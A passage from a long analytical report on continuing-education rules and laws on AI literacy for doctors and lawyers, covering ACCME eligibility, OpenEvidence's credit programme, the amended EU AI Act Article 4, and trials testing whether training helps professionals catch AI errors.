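A device startup remains eligible until it begins a regulatory submission, such as asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear its product. This is a reasonable dividing line for many devices, since the company can't sell the product until the FDA has dealt with the submission. It is much less useful for software that needs no FDA review, because a scribe company could have thousands of paying customers and never make a submission. ACCME would then have to decide whether a scribe is a healthcare product "used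 by or on patients". The scribe records patients, but doctors operate it, and the listing of software developers suggests the company is eligible.

ACCME lists records companies as eligible. However, its self-assessment questions include whether the organisation "or a part of" it sells healthcare products used by or on patients, and an organisation that answers yes is likely to be ineligible. A records company that sold a regulated AI device alongside its ordinary software might have to answer yes. If a separate subsidiary sold the device, only the subsidiary's owners and employees would be barred. The company's legal structure could therefore determine whether the people who built an AI tool may teach doctors about it.

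Sorting companies by their main business can also miss a funder with an obvious stake in what is taught. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, describes accredited Medscape courses funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris International. It quotes a complaint that no option in one exercise included quitting smoking. Medscape removed the courses after an investigation by the *BMJ* and widespread criticism. Cigarettes are not healthcare products, so ACCME's definition does not obviously cover the companies that make them.

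### Earning credit through OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a harder case, because drug companies pay for much of the service and clinicians now earn credit for learning from it. In July 2026 it launched a programme that gives continuing education credit to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician associates. A clinician looks something up, often while treating a patient, then considers how the material applies to her practice, identifies a key learning point, and writes about how it informs her knowledge or decisions. Physicians can also earn credit towards keeping their certification with some specialty boards.

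The programme is free for clinicians. The accredited provider is AKH, a healthcare education company. According to the announcement, AKH and OpenEvidence planned and implemented the activity together.

OpenEvidence earns its money mainly from advertising. In February 2026, MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) reported that drug advertising had pushed its annualized revenue past $100 million. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search*, citing The Information, put advertising revenue at about $150 million a year and included device companies among the advertisers. Sacra, which researches private companies, also lists licensing fees and paid features for health systems as sources of revenue. In December, however, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that hospitals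 could build the service into their records systems for free.

Whether OpenEvidence is eligible depends on what counts as its primary business. It resembles a publisher or a software developer, both of which are on the eligible list. Carrying drug advertisements, as medical journals do, does not by itself make a publisher ineligible. But OpenEvidence also resembles an advertising firm with ineligible clients, because it gives its service to doctors and charges drug companies to reach them. ACCME's definition does not specify whether to judge a business by what it provides or by who pays for it.

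The comparison with journals is imperfect. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* quotes medical journal editors' recommendations against selling advertisements to run beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO sells a subscription service that competes with OpenEvidence, so it benefits from this criticism. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told MedCity News that an advertisement appears only while the doctor waits for an answer. The company can use the topics a clinician engages with to tailor the advertisements she sees.

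ACCME offers to review a company's structure for a fee, but it is unclear whether OpenEvidence or AKH requested a review. Since ineligible companies cannot jointly provide courses, AKH presumably concluded that OpenEvidence was eligible. Clinicians can record their credits in CME Passport, an ACCME service, but that doesn't show that ACCME has ruled on the partnership.

OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers, which it says come from unconnected systems. If so, a drug company can't buy a favourable answer. This is an important safeguard, but it doesn't settle the company's status. In a related case, ACCME refuses to accredit an education business owned by an ineligible company, whatever barriers separate the two.

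The programme also gives clinicians another reason to use OpenEvidence, even if every answer is unbiased. Michael Robinson, whose firm invested in OpenEvidence, told MedCity News that more searches create more advertising space to sell.

### What the credit rewards

OpenEvidence argues that the best medical learning comes from real patient care, and that earning credit should not feel like an added task. This argument has some merit, since a doctor who looks up an unfamiliar drug for a patient may remember more than one who half listens to a lecture. Stopping to write about the answer might also lead her to notice a problem with it.

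But the steps described in the announcement don't include opening the cited studies or looking for what the answer left out. A clinician could earn credit for a thoughtful reflection on a wrong answer. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites NBC News interviews in which most doctors said they clicked on the sources only when a result was unexpected. Doctors who do this would catch some mistakes, but they wouldn't notice when a plausible answer omits an urgent test.

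Healio, a medical news and education company, started a similar scheme six months earlier. Clinicians can claim credit for eligible searches they make with its tool, Healio AI (Healio, 2026). The accredited provider is Healio's sister company, Vindico Medical Education.

ACCME's self-assessment questions indicate that an organisation may be ineligible for accreditation if it shares management with a sister company that sells healthcare products, advocates for ineligible companies or develops unaccredited education with them. Vindico's chief operating officer holds the same post at Healio Live, another part of the Healio business. Any overlap in management would matter only if Healio did one of those things, and Healio didn't explain in its announcement how it funds the AI tool.

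Credit for searching does not depend on advertising. Wolters Kluwer's *Turn everyday clinical questions into CME* offers credit through UpToDate Expert AI, which is part of a subscription service. Cleveland Clinic's *Point of Care/Internet Searching and Learning* offers up to half a credit for what it describes as a self-directed internet search activity.

ACCME exempts some self-directed learning from its rules on identifying and disclosing teachers' financial relationships. When providers use this exemption, they should direct learners only to resources that ineligible companies do not control. If AKH relied on it, AKH would still need to know whether OpenEvidence was an ineligible company.

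### ACCME's guidance and alert on AI

On 30 January 2026, ACCME gave providers more specific guidance on using AI in their courses. It bars advertisers and sponsors from influencing any AI system that recommends material in an accredited activity. People without relevant financial relationships must make all decisions about the use of AI. When learners ask an AI system clinical questions during a course, experienced clinicians must oversee the system itself, because nobody can review each answer in advance.

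On 14 April, ACCME's *Urgent Alert on the Use of AI in Accredited CE* (2026) set out what providers must do when learners interact with AI:

- test the AI on defined clinical scenarios before launch and document its accuracy and completeness
- give qualified clinicians the authority to intervene or stop the activity
- review the AI's output regularly, and validate it again when the system or its prompts change
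- sign contracts with vendors that give the provider access to records of what the AI generated and how learners used it
- keep product advertising away from learners during the activity

Providers should also clearly tell learners about the AI tool's limitations, including known areas of uncertainty. Providers remain solely responsible for the content the tool gives learners, even if a vendor runs it. ACCME can suspend the accreditation of a provider that doesn't comply.

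The alert appears to apply to the OpenEvidence programme, which runs on adapted versions of the company's usual models. Clinicians can ask OpenEvidence about almost any medical subject, so AKH would have to choose scenarios that represent a very wide range of questions. It would also need to know when the models changed, but OpenEvidence's ordinary terms let the company change content without notice. AKH may have negotiated better terms and tested thoroughly, but the launch announcement doesn't describe either.

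The advertising rule is hard to apply without knowing when the educational activity begins. Under the alert, clinicians must be able to take part in accredited education without being shown product advertisements. A drug advertisement on the waiting screen would break this rule if the activity begins when a clinician types her question, but might not if it begins only when she starts her reflection. The announcement does not say when the activity begins or whether OpenEvidence removes advertisements from searches that lead to credit.

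ACCME's president, Graham McMahon, argued for going further in a *JAMA* article published in May, two months before the OpenEvidence programme began. According to ACCME's summary, *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026), he wanted safeguards to keep AI tools that support clinical decisions free of advertising and commercial influence, and wanted clinicians to learn how AI fails. The article was an opinion piece, so it does not bind providers.

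The guidance and the alert both concern AI that providers use to plan, make or deliver courses. They don't settle who may teach about AI. Suppose an employee of a scribe company lectures on the limits of AI scribes, using slides she wrote herself. The alert's testing requirements don't apply, because the lecture involves no AI-generated content. The ordinary eligibility rules determine whether she may give it, and they probably allow it.

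### Rules for lawyers' courses

Lawyers' continuing education has no national equivalent of ACCME's test. Each state with a course requirement sets its own rules, and these tend to focus on what a course teaches rather than what its provider sells.

New York's programme rules define an accredited provider as a "person or entity" that the state's continuing legal education board has approved. A course must aim primarily to increase lawyers' professional competence. A sales pitch should fail that test, but a company that sells legal AI could pass it by teaching lawyers to do research with its product.

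California approves individuals and organisations as providers of continuing legal education. Under its standards, a course must be relevant to lawyers or have significant professional and practical content, and its teachers must have significant experience of the subject. In a course on AI, a vendor's engineer could meet the experience requirement more easily than most lawyers.

When North Carolina adopted its technology training requirement in 2018, its rule denied credit to any programme sponsored by the maker or seller of a technology tool, unless the programme dealt solely with using the tool for legal work. A vendor could therefore demonstrate its own product for credit, but the accredited part had to leave out information about buying it, such as prices and purchase terms.

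North Carolina's rule is clearer about product demonstrations than the New York and California standards described above. It protects lawyers from a sales pitch, but a demonstration can promote a product without mentioning the price. A company could spend an hour showing lawyers how quickly its tool drafts a brief, using only examples in which every quotation is correct, and the lawyers would earn their credit without seeing the tool make a mistake.

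None of these provisions requires a speaker to disclose a financial stake in an AI product. Lawyers at the New York bar's lecture series could see from the programme that some speakers worked for technology companies, and take that into account. This would be much harder with a law professor who owned shares in an AI company but was listed only under her university affiliation.

### Why vendors might stay eligible

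There are good reasons to let AI companies teach accredited courses. They often know more than anyone else about their products' errors, and few independent teachers could keep up with every product.

Vendors barred from accredited education could still offer the same lessons as webinars without credit, where ACCME's ban on marketing and its authority to suspend a provider would not apply. Some professionals would still attend, especially if their employer required it. Keeping vendors within the accredited system at least gives ACCME some control over their courses.

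A broad ban could also exclude hospitals and universities that develop AI, which the "primary business" test avoids. If ACCME made every organisation that sells or licenses medical AI ineligible, a university could lose accreditation for all its courses because one department had licensed out a piece of software.

A company can share what it knows without supplying the teacher, which weakens the argument from expertise. In one of ACCME's examples, a company's chief medical officer can't present the results of an early trial of its treatment for Crohn's disease, but someone who doesn't work for the company can. A scribe company could give its error records to an independent doctor, who would decide what to teach from them. This would work only if the company was willing to hand over the records, but leaving the company eligible doesn't oblige it to reveal them either.

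These arguments are also reasons to let vendors teach, not to exempt them from disclosure. An employee of an AI scribe company would know just as much about its product's errors if she had to begin by telling the audience who paid her.

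## What does the law require employers to teach?

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required almost every organisation that uses AI at work to address its staff's AI literacy. The duty applies to hospitals, law firms and schools as well as technology companies. Legislators weakened it in July 2026, six days before national authorities were due to start enforcing it.

### The old duty and the new one

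The original Article 4, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required organisations to take steps to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" in their staff and anyone else using AI systems for them. It covered what the Act calls providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Most organisations that employ professionals are deployers.

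The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others using AI on their behalf. They do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They must still consider what staff already know, where staff will use the AI, and whom it will affect.

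Lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort. A hospital with a duty of result would break the law whenever one of its doctors could not spot a missing allergy in an AI note, however good her training. Under a duty of effort, it would break the law only if it had not tried properly to train her. The original Article 4 fell somewhere between the two, because it set a target, the "sufficient level", but excused employers that had done their best and fallen short.

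The new version drops the target of a "sufficient level". Under the old version, an inspector could have argued that a 20-minute video left a hospital's nurses below that level. The hospital can now reply that the video supported their development, though the inspector could still object if it ignored the nurses' jobs and the tools they use.

The change may matter less in practice than on paper. The European Commission had already told employers in *AI Literacy*, its questions and answers on the original duty, that they did not have to measure what their staff knew. Without a test, it would have been hard to show that anyone's knowledge was insufficient.

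Neither version mentions finding errors. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. An employer could plausibly satisfy that by telling staff that AI makes mistakes, without giving them practice in finding any.

### What the three institutions wanted

In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested removing the duty from employers. It estimated that this would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum saving from all its proposed changes to the AI Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

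The table summarises the positions in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working document from the negotiations. The Council represents the member states' governments.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | The Commission and member states | Encourage employers to ensure a sufficient level of literacy |
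| Council | The Commission and member states | The same, with a reminder of the separate training rules for high-risk AI |
| Parliament | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy, with no guaranteed level |
| Final law | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with no guaranteed level |

Parliament, which adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, got most of what it wanted. It kept the duty binding on employers but gave up the "sufficient level", which the Commission and the Council had kept as something to encourage. The Commission's estimate assumed employers would no longer have a duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller.

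Legislators justified the change by arguing that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. But the original Article 4 already required employers to take the context into account. A two-person accountancy practice that uses a chatbot to draft emails clearly needs less training than a hospital, and the article did not require the same programme for both.

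Niestadt reports that CPME, which represents European doctors' national associations, wanted employers to keep the duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Europe's main consumer organisation and the EU's data protection authorities also opposed the Commission's proposal, while telecommunications companies supported it. Doctors had an interest in the outcome because they need the training and may take the blame for errors they miss.

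### A hospital with two AI tools

Suppose a German hospital uses an AI scribe in its clinics and an imaging tool that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. The hospital is a deployer of both. In *AI literacy*, its guidance on the amended duty, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider the risks of each system in its context, and keep up with changes.

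The law does not list particular lessons, but a careful hospital might choose these:

| Who | Tool | A useful lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic doctors and nurses | Scribe | Check each note for missing allergies and examinations that never happened |
| Secretaries who edit letters | Scribe | Ask the doctor about anything odd instead of tidying the sentence |
| Radiologists | Imaging tool | Know which patients and scans the maker did not test it on |
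| Emergency doctors | Imaging tool | Do not treat the lack of an alert as proof that there is no bleed |

Agency doctors and outside radiologists who use the tools for the hospital need the same training, because Article 4 also covers people working on an organisation's behalf. The press office may need some training too. The European Commission advised that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about specific risks such as hallucination.

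A doctor who consults a chatbot on her own phone is a harder case, because she may be using it to treat the hospital's patients and the hospital may not know. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends first finding out who uses which AI systems and for what purpose, which would help if doctors felt able to answer honestly.

The hospital does not need a certificate, an examination or an AI officer to comply. The Bundesnetzagentur recommends that the hospital record what training it gave, what the training covered, how long it lasted and who took part. It also suggests regularly checking whether the training met its objectives.

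A vendor's free course could meet part of the duty. The regulator accepts outside training and points organisations to free courses, including some from private initiatives. But a course on the scribe would not teach the radiologists about the imaging tool, and it might cover the scribe's features but not its risks. The hospital would have to fill any such gaps. It also could not safely rely on the manual, because the European Commission warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use might not be enough.

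Article 4 has no rule on conflicts of interest. The maker of the imaging tool could supply all of the German hospital's training on it without mentioning faults it knew of, although other laws might require it to disclose them. The hospital would have to notice for itself that the course was one-sided. In an accredited American course, ACCME's rules would generally prevent the company's employees from advising radiologists on when to use the product.

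### Enforcement and penalties

National market surveillance authorities, which usually check product safety, enforce Article 4. The Commission's AI Office now supervises some AI companies directly, but it has no power over their customers. If a hospital used ChatGPT, the AI Office might supervise OpenAI while a national authority supervised the hospital.

Each country sets its own penalties. The AI Act has no specific fine for breaches of Article 4, according to Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a blog post from a company that promotes AI literacy certificates. Penalties must be proportionate, and the European Commission expects them to be more likely when poor training has led to an incident. Countries can also decide how far to fine public bodies, so a public hospital might avoid a fine that a private one would have to pay.

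The original duty applied for almost 18 months, but the authorities gained their enforcement powers only in August 2026, after the weaker wording had replaced it. Inspectors reviewing a hospital's current training will therefore apply the new version. It is unclear whether any authority has yet penalised an employer under Article 4.

A hospital may worry more about a lawsuit from an injured patient than about an inspection. The AI Act gives patients no right to compensation, but they can sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed. The risk of a lawsuit gives the hospital a reason to teach more than Article 4 requires, or at least to keep better records.

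### The Commission's examples

The Commission published its questions and answers in May 2025. It has not made any particular course compulsory, but it runs a collection of training practices for employers to learn from. The early version, described in the European Commission's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), came from a survey limited to organisations that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing for the AI Act. By November 2025 the collection had grown to more than 40 examples, including courses, workshops and awareness events.

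The examples are mostly what companies chose to report about themselves, and a company with poor training had little reason to reply. Signatories of the AI Pact include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the survey also went to companies that sell AI. The AI Office checks submissions for transparency and reliability, but the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) says it does not endorse or evaluate the practices. Employers who copy a practice from it cannot assume they have complied with the law.

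A hospital could still find a good format there, such as separate courses for technical and non-technical staff, but it would not learn whether people who took them caught more errors. The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, which could include exercises with faulty AI output.

### Overseeing high-risk systems

The AI Act has a stricter training rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is closer to a duty of result. If a radiologist took a course but still could not judge the imaging tool's alerts, the hospital could not rely on the course to justify leaving her in charge of overseeing the tool.

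The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, although being aware of a bias does not necessarily prevent it. Few other laws mention automation bias explicitly.

The penalties are heavier too. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

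The European Union has postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as grading students or helping judges to research and interpret the law. For AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The hospital's imaging tool would probably fall under the later date. The scribe may not be high-risk if it only records and summarises consultations. The hospital would then have only the weaker duty in Article 4 for it.

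Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medical AI. According to Niestadt, European doctors have warned that changes to other EU laws, such as the one on medical devices, could stop the AI Act's high-risk safeguards from applying.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States appears to have no general federal or state law like Article 4, though some narrower laws cover public employees. A 2022 federal act requires the government to provide AI training, including on risks, for staff involved in buying technology, and Texas requires many state and local government employees to take certified AI training every year. Private employers mostly face indirect pressure. They can be liable when an employee's mistake injures someone, and under bar rules, law firm managers are expected to supervise their staff. The Joint Commission's guidance on AI training is voluntary for hospitals.

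The United Kingdom has no general AI literacy duty either, but some older laws partly overlap with such a duty. Employers must give staff the training they need to work safely, so far as is reasonably practicable. In England, hospitals and GP practices must also give staff the training necessary for their jobs, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects them, can act if they don't. That could include training on an AI scribe, but the rule doesn't mention AI, so an inspector would have to decide whether it was necessary.

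Some British and American employers have to comply with Article 4 anyway. The European Commission interprets the Act as covering organisations outside the EU if they use AI in the EU or their use of it affects people there. A New York law firm whose Paris office uses an AI research tool would therefore have to support the AI literacy of its lawyers there, even if it offered nothing to their colleagues in New York.

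## Does training help professionals catch AI errors?

An employer can usually satisfy such laws by showing that it offered a course, without showing that the course helped anyone catch errors. Few researchers have tested whether training helps professionals do this. Training does change how people use AI, but sometimes for the worse. In one experiment, the trained group gave more wrong answers than the untrained group, and in another, the trained group rejected more good advice.

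### What course evaluations measure

Woods and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of AI courses for healthcare workers, with about 2,160 learners in total. They sorted the results using the Kirkpatrick-Barr levels, a scale for judging what a training course has achieved. The table gives an invented example of each level for a course on AI scribes.

| Level | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
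| 1 | Whether learners liked the course | A doctor gives it four stars |
| 2a | Change in attitudes | She feels more confident about using the scribe |
| 2b | Change in knowledge or skills | She finds the missing allergy in a practice note |
| 3 | Change in behaviour at work | She checks real notes for allergies |
| 4a | Change in the organisation | Her clinic adds an allergy check to every note |
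| 4b | Benefit to patients | Fewer patients get a drug they are allergic to |

The courses produced improvements at levels 1 to 3. No study reached level 4, so none showed that a hospital worked differently afterwards or that a patient was better off. None assigned learners to a course at random. Most compared surveys or quizzes from before and after the course, but a learner's score can rise for other reasons, such as having seen similar questions already or having used ChatGPT at home in the meantime. Dropouts also make the results harder to interpret. In one 12-week online course, only 28 of 93 people finished, and they were probably the keenest.

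A larger study, *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026), tested 326 doctors from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course on using AI. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share of doctors who passed rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the doctors could use ChatGPT only in the second test, so the chatbot might account for the whole improvement. Letting them use it in both tests would have separated the effect of the course from the effect of the chatbot.

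The researchers considered a control group impractical because the course was the main reason doctors took part. Qunaibi also prepared and presented the course himself. The test measured clinical decisions rather than whether doctors noticed bad advice. After the course, the doctors were more confident in AI's accuracy, which could be good or dangerous depending on whether they also knew when to doubt it.

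Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes two studies led by Aalto University in Finland. In one, 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers didn't train anyone, so this doesn't show that a course would cause overconfidence. It does suggest that course organisers would learn more by testing people than by asking them how competent they feel.

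Continuing education in general has modest effects. A 2021 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, found that educational meetings probably improve health professionals' practice slightly and patients' health even less. Those meetings typically encouraged doctors to do something specific, such as follow a guideline. The habit of checking fluent AI-written notes for errors, when most notes have none, may be harder to teach.

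### Trained doctors and planted errors

Researchers can test error-catching directly by giving people AI advice that contains known mistakes. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

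Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given recommendations with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The scores average all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole gap came from the other three cases, the difference there was about 28 points. About 70% of the participants had consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

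Twenty hours of training evidently did not fully protect these doctors. The trial could not measure how much the training helped, because everybody in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done much worse or about the same.

The gap in scores also reflects more than automation bias. A doctor who recognized a planted error still had to solve the case on her own, while doctors in the other group had ChatGPT's usual advice. She could therefore score lower without having been fooled. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

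That help can be substantial. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed the same kind of cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups had trained for 20 hours, so the 29-point difference shows how much the AI helped trained doctors and doesn't measure the effect of the training.

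GPT-4o working alone outscored the doctors who used it by 11.5 points, so the doctors must have rejected or overlooked a lot of useful advice. Yet according to LUMS, the researchers' university, doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, where it seemed to have missed warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances. A course that simply told doctors to trust the AI more would have raised their average score but made them do worse in some of those cases.

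An earlier American trial got a different result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 without a comparable course. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced no statistically significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources. The two trials also used different models, cases and doctors, any of which could explain the different results, so the comparison doesn't establish that the 20 hours of training made the difference in Pakistan.

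### Adding an untrained group

To measure the effect of training, researchers have to give some people the AI without the training. The largest experiment of this kind with working professionals took place in 2023 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports the results for 758 of the firm's consultants. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to prompt it.

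About half the consultants developed ideas for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. The rest had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet appeared to contain the answer, but details in interview notes pointed to a different one, and GPT-4 tended to give the wrong answer.

| Group | Quality of the shoe work, out of 10 | Correct brand recommendation |
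|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 71% |
| GPT-4 and prompting materials | 5.86 | 60% |

The prompting materials slightly improved the work GPT-4 was good at. On the brand question, the consultants who received them did worst. A rough test using the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two AI groups about 8% of the time, so the materials may not have done any harm. But nothing indicates that they helped consultants notice the AI was wrong.

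The consultants with the materials also finished the brand task about five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, and their recommendations scored higher for coherence. A manager reviewing the work could easily have preferred theirs. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, part of the business school that helped fund the study, points out that professionals have no obvious way to tell which kind of task they are facing.

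GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones might solve the brand question easily. The finding remains relevant because many courses for professionals still concentrate on prompts and productivity, and it is the best available evidence of what such teaching does when the tool is wrong.

For lawyers, the nearest equivalent is an experiment with 164 law students. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave them an exam on identifying the legal issues raised by a set of facts. One group had no AI, another could choose to use a language model, and a third had the same option plus about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share of students who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised grades by 0.27 points, roughly a third of a letter grade, compared with access alone. Access without training did not improve performance.

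The training took only ten minutes, so the result is encouraging for teaching lawyers to use AI productively. But the researchers graded the students' legal analysis, which a model can help with by suggesting an issue the student had missed. Checking whether a quotation appears in a judgment is a different skill. Although its absence has led to many sanctions, no published trial appears to have compared trained and untrained lawyers on it.

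The clearest test of whether training affects how people accept and reject AI advice was done with school students. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian students in their final year to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how the chatbot works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answer to each, and four of those answers were wrong.

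Students who read the longer text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, which had learned less about its limits. That difference could easily be due to chance. Students who read the longer text also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group. Across all eight puzzles, they made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the control group.

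These estimates are imprecise because the analysis included only 36 students. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce reliance on wrong advice, including one that found fewer mistakes of both kinds. Four minutes of reading is too little to test AI education in general, though some employees get about that much from a policy document.

Across both groups, students rejected a wrong answer 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. This matters to anyone who designs a course, because someone who notices that the AI is wrong still needs to know enough about the subject to correct it.

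### Switching and resisting

The Estonian results show why a single score can hide the effects of training, since a course may make people better at rejecting bad advice but worse at accepting good advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the two separately. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, 16 each. A doctor first answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, and could change her mind. Two rates describe what the doctors did:

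- The switching rate covers cases in which the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which she changed to the AI's answer.
- The resistance rate covers cases in which the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

The switching rate and the resistance rate should both be as close to 100% as possible. A doctor who always follows the AI would have a switching rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who always ignores it would have the reverse. Cases where the doctor and the AI gave the same answer don't count, because the advice could not have changed the doctor's answer.

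The doctors switched in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, so they gained much more from its right answers than they lost to its wrong ones.

The rates varied sharply with the doctors' opinions of the sources. Chanda and colleagues asked them to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they believed it.

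| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. In 15 of 23 cases, a doctor abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have a supporting citation.

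The numbers for incorrect advice are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign good citations to answers. The doctors' opinions of the answers may also partly have influenced their ratings of the citations, since a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing might have judged its sources more generously, despite the instructions.

"Look for a source" is a weak lesson, though it has some use. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated it thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. But these doctors had considered whether the source supported the answer, as many courses would tell them to do, and they were still often misled when it seemed to.

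A better lesson might ask doctors to look for questions the source leaves unanswered, such as whether it concerns the same kind of patient, and to search for a source that disagrees. Nobody has tested whether that would help. Telling lawyers to read the source is better advice, because they can check whether a quotation appears on the page. But judging whether a real case supports an argument is closer to what the dermatologists had to do.

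### When more resistance means fewer correct answers

Suppose a hospital teaches its doctors to be more suspicious of an AI tool. Before the course, when a doctor and the tool disagree and only one of the two is right, the doctors resist 40% of the tool's wrong advice and switch to 64% of its right advice. After the course, they resist 80% of the wrong advice but switch to only 50% of the right advice. These figures are invented, although the 64% matches the rate in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

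If the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, then before the course the doctors get about 51 correct answers by switching to the AI's answer (64% of 80) and 8 by keeping their own (40% of 20). The table shows how the course changes the total.

| AI is right in | Correct answers before the course | Correct answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 disagreements | 51 + 8 = 59 | 40 + 16 = 56 |
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 32 + 20 = 52 | 25 + 40 = 65 |

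The same course reduces the hospital's correct answers by three with the better tool and increases them by 13 with the worse one. On average, it adds 0.40 correct answers for each case the AI gets wrong and removes 0.14 for each case the AI gets right. The two effects cancel out when the AI is right in about 74 of 100 disagreements.

Real tools can be on either side of that line. In the dermatology study, CORA was right in 171 (78%) of the 219 disagreements in which either it or the doctor was right. A course with the invented effects would have slightly reduced the number of correct answers in that study. If its organisers had tested the doctors only on planted errors, they would have reported that resistance had doubled.

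Counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally harmful. When the AI is right in 80 disagreements, the course prevents 8 wrong switches and causes about 11 missed corrections. The course is still worthwhile if a wrong switch does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a missed correction. That could be true of a tool that suggests drug doses to doctors who already choose safe ones. It is less likely for a tool that flags possible cancers, where ignoring correct advice can be fatal.

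The best amount of suspicion also depends on who is using the tool. An experienced specialist who disagrees with the tool will be right more often than a trainee who does, so she loses less by resisting it. As tools improve, they will tend to be right in a larger share of disagreements, so a course that once improved doctors' decisions could later make them worse if it isn't updated.

A course that made professionals better at resisting bad AI advice, without making them less likely to accept good advice, would help however accurate the tool was. It would have to teach them to tell the two apart, since general suspicion makes people more likely to reject both.

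### Practice

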